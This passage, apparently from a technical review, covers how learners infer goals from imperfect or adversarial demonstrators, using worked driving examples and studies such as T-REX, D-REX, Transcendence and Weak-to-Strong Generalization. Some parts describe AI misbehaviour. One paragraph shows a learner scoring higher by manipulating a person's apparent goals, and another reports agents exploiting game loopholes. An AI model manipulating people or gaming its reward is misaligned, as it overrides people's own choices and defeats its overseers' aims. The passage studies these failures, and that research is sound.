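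The learner makes at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of rules. Its own answer always has at least as much weight behind it as the expert's, so the weight it removes is at least as great as the weight it adds, and the total never rises above $|\mathcal{R}|$. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule. After $M$ mistakes, that weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the total:

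$$2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|$$

With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it faces. With an unweighted majority vote among the remaining rules, mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules. If the learner may offer three answers and needs only one to be correct, a version of the method makes at most nine mistakes.

When the expert sometimes gives poor answers, the learner lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the expert instead of discarding them. It can still do nearly as well as the expert, but it may need more data. Halving the upper limit on how far it falls short of the expert takes twice as many answers when they are all perfect, but may take four times as many when some are flawed.

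The method is closely related to the game of Syed and Schapire. If each marking rule counts as a feature, both learners try to do at least as well as the expert under every rule at once. Joshi and colleagues emphasise that such a learner neither clones the expert nor identifies the true reward. If every answer were correct, for example, the learner could succeed without any data, but no finite set of demonstrations would let it reproduce the expert's choice of answers to infinitely many questions.

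This work has not yet shown that the approach is practical for language models. A direct implementation has to store and update every reward function in the class, and their number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The work also leaves open which class of rewards an engineer should use and how to use what a model learned before fine-tuning.

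## Estimating how reliable the expert is

An expert chooses between two options, A and B, ten times and picks A seven times. One option is better, and the learner starts with no idea which. If each of the expert's choices is right with probability $c$, the learner's probability that A is better becomes

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{c^7(1-c)^3}{c^7(1-c)^3 + c^3(1-c)^7} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right)^4}$$

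The same ten choices can count for A, against it, or not at all, depending on what the learner assumes about $c$:

| Assumption about $c$ | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| $c$ is 0.6 | 84% |
| $c$ is 0.3 | 3% |
| $c$ may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with equal probability | 50% |
| $c$ may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1, with equal probability | 89% |

Seeing more of the expert's choices doesn't help a learner that allows any value of $c$. If the expert picks A 700 times in 1,000, the learner becomes almost sure that $c$ is close to either 0.7 or 0.3, but it still can't tell which, so its probability for A stays at 50%.

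Ruling out experts who do worse than chance breaks the tie. The formula for a noisily rational expert does this because it never makes the expert more likely to choose the worse option. Testing the expert can also break the tie. Suppose the learner allows any value of $c$, but the expert also answers five similar questions that the learner can check, and gets them all right. The probability that A is better then rises from 50% to 93%.

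### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from competence

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the same problem affects every attempt to infer goals from behaviour. The paper models an expert as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the expert's skills, biases and false beliefs. The learner can observe only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

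For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Unless the learner assumes something about the planner, a driver's habits are therefore compatible with every possible goal.

Watching the driver in new situations doesn't solve this. If she drives past the bakery only when it is open, a learner that assumes she is fairly rational can conclude that she wants bread. But a learner that allows for any planner can always suppose that she makes one kind of mistake when the bakery is open and another when it is shut. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their result even for a learner that already knows what the expert would do in every situation.

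Three of the explanations that fit any behaviour would lead a learner to act in completely different ways:

| Explanation of the driver's behaviour | What a learner that believed it would do |
|---|---|
| She wants to do exactly what she does | Copy her every action |
| She wants nothing and acts from habit | Anything, since all plans are equally good |
| She wants to avoid everything she does, and always fails | Anything except what she does |

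More ordinary explanations of a person's behavior also have an opposite that fits equally well. For example, a driver who tries to arrive early and usually succeeds behaves just like one who tries to arrive late and usually fails.

A wrong explanation can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the learner follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if each of two roads could be worth anything from −1 to 1, a learner that takes the wrong one could lose 2. Tossing a coin protects it equally whichever road is better, but it could still lose 1 on average.

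Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on a reward function yields the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The three explanations in the table need only a few more lines of code than the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Turning an ordinary explanation into its opposite adds little more than two minus signs.

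The true explanation is probably longer, because it must describe how the expert's biases work. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer but don't prove it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation takes a single character. They assume a more reasonable language, in which simple operations have short programs.

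The theorem applies only to a learner that will consider any planner. People routinely judge what others want and where they are going wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. Such an assumption can be modest, as in the opening example, where it was enough to assume that the expert does no worse than chance. But it also has to be true, and a driver who takes the long road every morning because she wrongly thinks the short one is closed does worse than chance.

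### Learning the expert's biases

Evidence about how an expert reaches a decision can help distinguish between goals that would lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and must call or fold. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have concluded from the cards that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. If Alice were a program, someone could read the code to check whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour. If Alice is human, someone would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents.

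Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn from behaviour how an expert plans. They assumed that the expert plans in the same way in similar environments. That doesn't rule out an expert who consistently wants the opposite of what it achieves, so they also assumed either that the expert is close to optimal or that the learner knows what the expert wants in some of the tasks.

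Their learner represents the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. In tasks where the reward is known, the learner adjusts the network until its policy matches the expert's, so the network acquires the expert's biases. In the other tasks, it keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the policies match. For example, if a student always underestimates how long her papers will take, the learner could discover this from papers she certainly wanted to finish. When she later misses a deadline, it would not conclude that she wanted to miss it.

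The simulated experts moved around small grids. Some gave in to small rewards near their path, some misjudged the risk of slipping into a dangerous area, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning these biases could produce better inferences than assuming the wrong ones, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from planning with a neural network, which is less accurate than an exact planning algorithm. A designer would often have done better using an exact algorithm with a slightly wrong model of the expert.

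Shah and colleagues expected the method to improve as researchers developed better planning networks, so their result does not show that biases are unlearnable. The method also assumes that the expert always plans in the same way, which is a more lasting problem. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, biases learned from a student's papers may not explain how she drives.

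### Learning from the expert's results

Seeing how an expert's choices turn out gives a learner evidence that the choices alone don't provide. Jarne Ornia and colleagues study a learner that sees only the results. For example, a car might record whether its driver arrived on time each day, but not which road she took. The goal of arriving on time is given, so only the roads and the driver's competence are uncertain.

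In the general problem, called a multi-armed bandit, the learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions with uncertain outcomes. It considers a number of possible *worlds*, each of which gives the probability of every outcome for every action. Suppose the car considers two worlds equally likely:

| | Chance of arriving on time by road X | Chance of arriving on time by road Y |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 90% | 10% |
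| World 2 | 30% | 60% |

A car that fully trusts the driver assumes she always takes the best road, so it expects her to be on time on 90% of mornings in World 1 and 60% in World 2. If she is on time on nine mornings out of ten, World 1 becomes almost ten times as likely as World 2. The car concludes that road X is better without having seen her take it. If the best road got her there on time equally often in both worlds, a fully trusting car couldn't learn which world it was in from how often she was on time.

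Jarne Ornia and colleagues also calculate what the expert's results are worth to a learner that uses Thompson sampling. At each step, this learner picks a world at random according to its current probabilities, then takes the action that would be best there. Its *regret* is the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. After $T$ steps, with the expert's results $D$ available from the start,

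$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le C\sqrt{T\left(H(A^*) - I(A^*; D)\right)}$$

Here $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem, $H(A^*)$ is the learner's initial uncertainty about which action is best, and $I(A^*; D)$ is how much the expert's results reduce that uncertainty on average. With eight equally likely actions, the initial uncertainty is three bits. If the results remove two of those bits, the upper limit on regret falls by 42%.

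### How a trusting learner becomes confidently wrong

Suppose World 1 is real and the driver takes the right road, X, on only 80% of mornings. Her trips on road Y lower her on-time rate to 74%. The trusting car predicts a rate of 90% in World 1 and 60% in World 2, so if she is on time on 74 mornings out of 100, it assigns a 99.8% probability to World 2. It then takes road Y and arrives on time one morning in ten. More results from the driver would make the car more confident in this wrong conclusion.

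With enough data, a trusting learner settles on the world whose best action would give results closest to those it has seen. Let $q$ be the probabilities of the results the expert actually produces, and let $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{false}}$ be the probabilities for the best action in the real world and in a false one. The learner prefers the false world when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p_{\text{false}}) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p_{\text{true}})$$

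where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, this happens once the driver takes the wrong road on more than about 16% of mornings. Below that threshold, the car would still identify World 1, though it would need more mornings to do so. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe a similar threshold for an adversary who replaces some of an expert's results with others chosen to suggest a false world.

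A learner past the threshold need not go on losing reward at every step, as they say it will, if it also counts its own results. In World 2, a car should arrive on time by road Y on 60% of mornings, so a car that is nearly always late on that road has strong evidence against World 2. About eleven trips on road Y would typically bring the car back to even odds. It could take far longer if the car kept giving the driver's results more weight than its own.

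To avoid the error in the first place, the learner can treat the expert's policy as another unknown. If $\pi_e(a)$ is the probability that the expert takes action $a$, the chance of a result $y$ in world $\theta$ is

$$P(y \mid \theta, \pi_e) = \sum_a \pi_e(a)\, P(y \mid \theta, a)$$

The learner then updates its beliefs about $\theta$ and $\pi_e$ together. Suppose the car initially treats every share of mornings on which the driver might take road X, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. In World 1, she would be on time 74% of the time if she took road X on 80% of mornings. In World 2, no mix of the roads would make her on time more than 60% of the time. The 100 mornings that led the trusting car to assign 99.8% probability to World 2 therefore lead this car to assign 99.5% probability to World 1.

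This car succeeds with almost no assumptions about the driver's competence because it knows the goal and sees her results. But it would fail with some pairs of worlds. If the chances in World 2 were 10% for road X and 90% for road Y, a good driver in one world would get the same results as a bad driver in the other, and the car's belief would stay at 50%. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also assume that the expert's policy never changes and that she can't invent results. In larger problems, updating both beliefs exactly takes too much computation, so they approximate the update with a weighted sample of worlds and policies.

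### Choosing whose results to learn from

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also consider a learner that can process only one result at each step, either its own or the expert's. Under their rule, the learner uses the source expected to reveal more about which action is best. If the car starts with equal probabilities for the two worlds, one of its own trips reveals about 0.25 bits on average, and one result from a fully trusted driver reveals about 0.09 bits. If the car has no information about how often the driver takes each road, her result reveals only about 0.002 bits.

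The rule looks only one step ahead, so it can undervalue an unfamiliar expert. The car learns almost nothing about the driver's reliability from the first result, although 100 results would make it nearly certain.

Three sets of simulations used 500 possible worlds and 50 actions:

| Outcomes of the best action | Effect of having expert results from the start | Effect of choosing a source at each step |
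|---|---|---|
| The same in every world | No benefit | The learner correctly ignored the expert |
| Slightly different in each world | Almost no regret with 2,000 results | 8% and 12% less regret than learners with one source, after 2,000 steps |
| Always exactly 2 in the real world | No regret with 5 results | 99% less regret than a learner without an expert, after 500 steps |

The expert in these simulations always took the best action. In another test, with 20 actions, the expert took the best action half the time and otherwise chose at random. When the best action had a distinctive result, a learner that trusted this expert completely had high regret throughout. A learner that also estimated the expert's policy detected that the expert was unreliable and switched to learning mostly from its own results. This protected it from the expert's mistakes, but it made little use of the expert's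 demonstrations, even though the expert was right at least half the time.

Further tests compared honest mistakes with deception. The learner did no better with an expert who chose evenly among the wrong actions than with no expert at all, and it did worse with a mostly adversarial expert. In both cases, the learner still reached zero regret when enough of the results were genuine.

### Weighting and excluding demonstrations

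With several experts, a learner can give more weight to the better ones. Suppose they choose independently between the same two options, and expert $i$ is right with probability $c_i$. Bayes' rule then gives each expert's vote a weight of

$$w_i = \ln\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}$$

An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so the first outweighs five experts like the second. An expert who is right half the time has a weight of zero. One who is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so her vote for A counts as evidence for B. Ignoring her would waste that evidence, but it may be wiser if she is an adversary, because once she realises that the learner does the opposite of what she shows it, she can mislead it by demonstrating the right action.

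The learner can partly estimate these reliabilities without knowing any correct answers. Two independent experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(c_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(c_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose, over many choices, the first and second of three experts agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%. Reliabilities of 90%, 80% and 60% would produce these figures, but so would 10%, 20% and 40%. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, good experts look the same as bad ones with the opposite goal. The learner has to assume most of the experts do better than chance. It also has to assume their mistakes are independent, because experts who share a false belief will agree and look reliable.

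Some summaries of the data, such as the median, limit the harm from a minority of adversaries without identifying them. For example, suppose seven honest drivers' trips imply that avoiding a speed bump is worth between 2 and 6 minutes, with an average of 4, while two adversaries' trips imply 1,000 minutes each. The average over all nine is about 225 minutes, but the median stays between 2 and 6. This protection fails if adversaries supply half the data or more.

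For cloning, an engineer can weight each record's contribution to the loss according to its estimated quality. The estimate needs a basis, such as scores, people's rankings of the demonstrations, or a few trusted examples. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared several methods on three simulated robots, using ten expert demonstrations. One method, CLARE, also uses records of mixed quality and weights them by how well they fit the distribution of the data. Most methods performed similarly on one robot, but CLARE did significantly worse on the other two than the methods Wei and colleagues proposed. They had expected this because CLARE needs more expert demonstrations to work well.

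A single trusted expert may also deserve less than full weight. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, derive a rule for information from any partly trusted source. If the learner's degree of trust is $\tau$, it should replace the stated probability of a signal $s$ under each hypothesis $\omega$ with

$$\tau\,\sigma(s \mid \omega) + (1-\tau)\,\rho(s \mid \omega)$$

where $\sigma$ describes the source if it works as claimed and $\rho$ describes it if it does not. Suppose a trustworthy driver takes the long road on 90% of mornings if she likes the view and 1% if she cares only about time. One trip by the long road then favours the view by 90 to 1. If the car's trust is 0.9, and an untrustworthy driver would take the long road half the time whatever her goal, the trip favours the view by only 15 to 1.

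This rule also gives less weight to rare events. If the two chances were 0.9% and 0.01%, the ratio would still be 90 to 1, but the partly trusting car would barely change its estimate, because an untrustworthy driver would be a much more likely explanation for the trip. Noor and Yang give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, which is so improbable that the recipient suspects a scam.

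The learner must also decide whether unreliability applies to each demonstration separately or to the expert as a whole. If each trip has a separate chance of being unreliable, ten trips by the long road are still overwhelming evidence that the driver likes the view. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the driver is an adversary who would take the long road every morning whatever her employer wants. Then no number of trips can shift the car's odds by more than a factor of 10. Treating a persistent source of error as a series of independent errors can therefore make a learner far too confident.

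### Experts with false beliefs

An expert with a wrong picture of the world may plan well within it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, try to recover that picture. They assume the expert is noisily rational, but calculate the value of each action from what the expert *believes* will happen:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

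$T$ is the probability the expert assigns to each next situation $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the value of being there. Ordinary IRL assumes that $T$ is correct and infers $R$. Reddy and colleagues first infer $T$ from tasks in which $R$ is known, then use that $T$ to infer $R$ in new tasks. For example, if a driver takes the long road even when she is rushing someone to hospital, the car can infer that she believes the short road is slow or closed. Her daily trips on the long road then give the car no reason to conclude that she likes it.

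One known goal is not enough to infer the expert's beliefs, because the learner could explain any behavior by supposing that the expert believes every action leads straight to that goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several goals, and sometimes also assume that the expert's beliefs are fairly close to the truth. In a simulated grid, ordinary IRL failed to learn the rewards of experts with false beliefs, but succeeded when it used the recovered beliefs. Inferring the beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first.

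Reddy and colleagues also asked twelve people to play a spacecraft-landing game. The players often crashed, and their choices would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. To follow the players' intentions rather than their commands, the learner used this slower version to work out where a player expected each command to take the craft, then chose the command that would actually take it there. Players landed successfully significantly more often with this help, and their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

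Nobody knew the players' true beliefs, so the study can't confirm that the learner recovered them. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which may have made the game easier whatever the players believed. The simplest explanation may be that the players understood the physics but couldn't react fast enough.

A learner that considers people irrational may also have reason to interfere much more. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person plans imperfectly, a learner that can change her behaviour can score higher, by the person's own goals, if it turns her into a perfect planner. It may even gain by changing what she seems to want. Suppose leaving a driver alone is worth 10 points, while manipulating her into pursuing something easy is worth 500 if she truly wants it and 8 if she doesn't. Even if the learner is 99% sure that she doesn't, manipulating her scores about 12.9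 on average, and the calculation gives no value to letting her decide for herself.

Wei and colleagues also infer the expert's picture of the world, but they begin by assuming that it is accurate. Their learner chooses a reward and a picture $\hat P$ to maximise the average of

$$\log \hat\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \log \hat P(s' \mid s,a)$$

over the recorded steps. The first term measures how well the reward and the picture together explain the expert's action $a$, and the second measures how well the picture predicts what happened next. The higher $\lambda$ is, the more accurate the learner assumes the expert's beliefs to be.

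When $\lambda$ is high, the learner's model must fit the recorded outcomes but can still vary where there are no records. The learner can best explain why a knowledgeable expert avoided those places by assuming that going there turns out badly. For example, if an experienced driver never uses a certain side street, the learner assumes that it is slow. Wei and colleagues show that the learner is then approximately planning for the worst case outside the data, which protects it from relying on shortcuts that exist only in its faulty model.

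In a five-by-five grid, the learner had to infer which cell was the expert's goal. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it gave the correct cell a probability of 21% and wrongly inferred that the expert could make illegal diagonal moves towards the goal. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the probability rose to 43% and the illegal moves became rarer. On the simulated robots, at least one of the two versions of the method achieved the best score in six of nine settings and came very close in two more. In the ninth, the records covered few of the situations in the expert's demonstrations, and Wei and colleagues suggest that the learner became too cautious.

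These experts were skilled, so the assumption was reasonable. Wei and colleagues leave experts with biased beliefs to future work. For example, a driver might avoid the short road because she wrongly thinks it is closed. If the car has no records of that road and is designed on the assumption that she knows the city well, it will avoid the road too. Reddy and colleagues' method could correct her mistake, but only if the car has records of her pursuing goals that were already known.

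### Experts who are teaching

A choice that looks like a mistake may be a lesson. Suppose that a driver's goal is one of two possibilities, which the car considers equally likely:

| | Value if she cares only about time | Value if she also dislikes speed bumps |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 10 |
| Back road, with speed bumps | 9 | 2 |
| Smooth detour | 6 | 6 |

If the driver just goes to work, she takes the main road whether or not she minds speed bumps, so the car can't learn which is true. When the main road closes for repairs, the car will choose the detour, worth 6 points, over the back road, worth 5.5 on average. If she cares only about time, she loses 3 points every morning as a result. She can prevent this by taking the back road once while the car is watching. She loses 1 point that day, but the car learns that she doesn't mind speed bumps.

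Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and other researchers proposed in 2016, models learning from a person as a game between the person and a robot. Both try to maximize the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person's best strategy may therefore be to give a demonstration that teaches the robot about the reward, rather than the one that would earn the most reward by itself.

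A clone that copied the driver's lesson would take the back road every morning and lose a point each time. A learner that mistook the lesson for an ordinary trip would treat her choice as a probable slip. With $\beta = 4$, a driver choosing between the main and back roads would slip in this way on about 44% of trips if she cares only about time, and on about 12% if she dislikes bumps. The learner would therefore become just 79% sure that she cares only about time, whereas it could be certain if it recognised the trip as a lesson.

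A learner can also go wrong by treating ordinary behavior as a lesson. Suppose a driver who cares only about time takes the main road without trying to teach the car anything. A learner that treats her choice as a lesson will infer that she would have taken the bumpy back road if she didn't mind bumps, and will wrongly conclude that she dislikes them.

Teaching also makes it harder to filter demonstrations by quality. An instructor might deliberately let a car drift towards the edge of its lane to show how to bring it back. A filter that scores trips by how well the car stays in its lane would give this trip a low weight, although a clone may need such examples to learn how to recover from its own errors.

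## Learning to do better than the demonstrator

A learner can surpass a fallible expert by practising against a known reward, or by knowing in advance which features are good, as in Syed and Schapire's driving tests. Some learners have surpassed their teachers without either, by using a ranking of the demonstrations to work out what makes one better than another. Others did so by averaging out the mistakes of many experts, or because they already knew more about the task than the teacher did.

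### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

Suppose a driver's recorded trips took 30, 25 and 20 minutes, and someone ranks them in that order from worst to best. A learner that tries to make all three trips look sensible may conclude that the driver is in no hurry. If it tries to explain the ranking instead, it will conclude that shorter trips are better, so it will prefer a 12-minute route that the driver never took.

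Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation). A neural network assigns a reward $\hat r(s)$ to each situation, and the engineer trains it to give higher totals to higher-ranked trajectories. The network's probability that trajectory $\tau_j$ outranks $\tau_i$ is

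$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}$$

If the totals are 5 and 3, for example, the network gives the first trajectory an 88% chance of ranking higher. Training raises the probability given to the higher-ranked trajectory in each pair. The learner then practises by reinforcement learning, using the network's output as its reward. A ranking also rules out the explanation that the expert wants nothing, because a reward of zero everywhere would make all trajectories equally good.

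Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game they recorded 12 demonstrations by a program at different stages of its training, ranked them by their true scores and hid the score display from the network. In most games they trained the network on pairs of short clips instead of whole trajectories, which produced thousands of training pairs from 12 recordings. T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven of the eight games.

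Rankings based on true scores are unusually accurate, so Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with less accurate ones. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. When paid online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations from videos, their rankings matched the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games. On the simulated robots, ranking demonstrations in the order the program produced them usually worked about as well as ranking them by score. This suggests that a learner could get its ranking by watching a beginner improve.

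### Making a ranking out of noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, first train a clone on unranked demonstrations. They then run the clone and, with probability $\epsilon$, replace each action with a random one. In the Atari tests, they recorded 20 games at each of five values of $\epsilon$ from 0.02 to 1. D-REX ranks games with less noise above those with more, and the rest of the method is the same as T-REX.

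The best demonstrations came from different sets in the two studies:

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
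| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX also beat the best demonstration on both simulated robots in its tests. However, each figure in the table is the highest average among three training runs, and the researchers used the true score to pick that run. A learner without access to that score could not have made the same choice.

A learner that extrapolates beyond its demonstrations can fail. In Pong, the T-REX network learned to reward long games without a clear winner, and in Hero the learner scored nothing. The huge Q*bert scores are also doubtful evidence that the learner had learned the expert's goal. T-REX found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration contained, and D-REX used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

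Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove a condition that guarantees that a learner will beat the average demonstration:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible policy. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the feature totals of the best policy and the learner's, and $\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a largest reward error of 0.01, the second term is 2. If the learner also plans perfectly, it is certain to do better than an expert who falls short by more than 2 points. The condition is therefore easier to meet when the expert is worse, because the learned reward can contain larger errors.

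D-REX assumes that the clone does better than random behaviour and gets steadily worse as the noise increases. This would not hold for the expert on the frozen lake, who never reached the goal, because random moves can't score less than zero. In the games and robot tasks that Brown, Goo and Niekum measured, performance did fall almost steadily. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not hold in more complex domains. It adds that both methods fix the reward before the learner starts practising, so the learner may reach situations that the data used to learn the reward didn't cover.

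Adding noise to a clone of an expert can show how much the expert's random slips hurt performance, but it is less informative about a consistent mistake. Suppose a driver always takes the long road because she thinks the short one is closed. Adding random turns to her clone makes its trips slower and also takes it off the long road. A network could therefore fit the resulting ranking equally well by rewarding speed or by rewarding being on the long road. The learner would take the short road if the network rewarded speed, but would repeat the driver's mistake if it rewarded being on the long road.

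### Averaging out independent mistakes

Suppose five experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority is right when at least three of them are right:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.837$$

If five experts are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 such experts, it would be right about 98% of the time. But if all the experts make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many there are. If they share only some mistakes, part of the gain remains. Suppose a common misconception misleads everyone on 20% of questions, and each expert is independently right on 87.5% of the others. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 79% of the time, and adding experts could never raise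 that above 80%.

A clone can reproduce the effect of this kind of vote without anyone counting the answers, because with enough data it learns what share of experts would give each answer. If it samples answers in those proportions, it does only as well as the average expert. To get the benefit of a vote, the engineer lowers the *temperature* $\tau$, which usually means raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. If 70% of experts give the right answer and 30% the wrong one, the clone is right 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% of the time at 0.25. At temperatures near zero, it almost always gives the most common answer.

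*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as a model outperforming every expert in its training data. The paper proves that sampling at low temperature can achieve this even with a single expert, if that expert usually acts correctly and otherwise acts at random. For example, a driver who takes the better road on 80% of mornings does worse than a clone that always takes her most common road.

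Researchers tested the idea by training models to predict the next character in transcripts of online chess games. The models never saw a board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. Each played 300 games against a chess engine. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, while the third did not exceed 1500.

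Most of the improvement came from a few positions. In 100 games played by the weakest model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, but the gain exceeded five percentage points in some positions. We would expect this if weak players usually choose reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, each in their own way.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because stronger players' mistakes vary less. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the same may not be true of a 1500 player and a 2000 player. They found that the recorded moves did vary less in the data with higher rating limits, but they could measure this only in common positions, because most positions in the middle of a game occur just once. They also caution that averaging out errors is not evidence that a model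 can find solutions beyond any human expert.

### Combining what specialists know

Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a clone can still do well if the people who know the answer write about it more often. Suppose one of five experts is a lawyer who knows a point of law, and the other four believe the same wrong answer. If everyone writes about it equally often, the wrong answer makes up 80% of the records. If the lawyer writes about it nine times as often as each of the others, the right answer makes up 69%, and a clone sampled at low temperature will give that answer every time.

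Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this *skill selection* in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, where they tested it alongside voting. They invented a large set of facts, simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. In the voting test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. A minority of correct answers was enough because the errors were scattered over many wrong answers. When the experts specialised and wrote mostly about what they knew, models reached almost perfect accuracy with enough experts, even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

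A harder test required the model to combine facts that no single expert knew all of. For example, one expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's official language. Models answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Rewording some of the training data raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact, which splits the question into two that individual experts could answer, raised it above 60%.

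The simulated experts' knowledge and errors were controlled, unlike those of real experts. A designer who wants to rely on the crowd needs to know whether its errors are independent, or whether people write more about what they understand. If neither is true, lowering the temperature makes the clone repeat a common mistake more consistently.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

A learner may already know how to do a task and need the expert only to show which task to do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this possibility in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They used a small language model as the teacher and a larger one as the student.

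They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three results:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

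If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of zero.

The teacher labels separate questions instead of demonstrating a sequence of actions, so the student's answer to one question doesn't affect the next. Even in the chess test, the student chose only the first move of each puzzle. These experiments therefore don't show whether a student can recover from its own mistakes over a long task, which is where cloning often fails.

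Students almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their teachers, but they recovered almost none of it with the smallest teachers. Training a series of models, each a little larger than its teacher, improved results on the puzzles. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, where they usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

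A student trained on unlimited labels from a teacher should eventually reproduce all the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that their students avoided this because they had already learned useful concepts and saw relatively few labels. The teacher's mistakes also seem to have been hard to imitate, since larger students copied fewer of them. But when students were much larger than their teacher, they often improved at first and then got worse as they learned its mistakes.

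Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for trusting its own answers. For a yes-or-no question, the loss has the form

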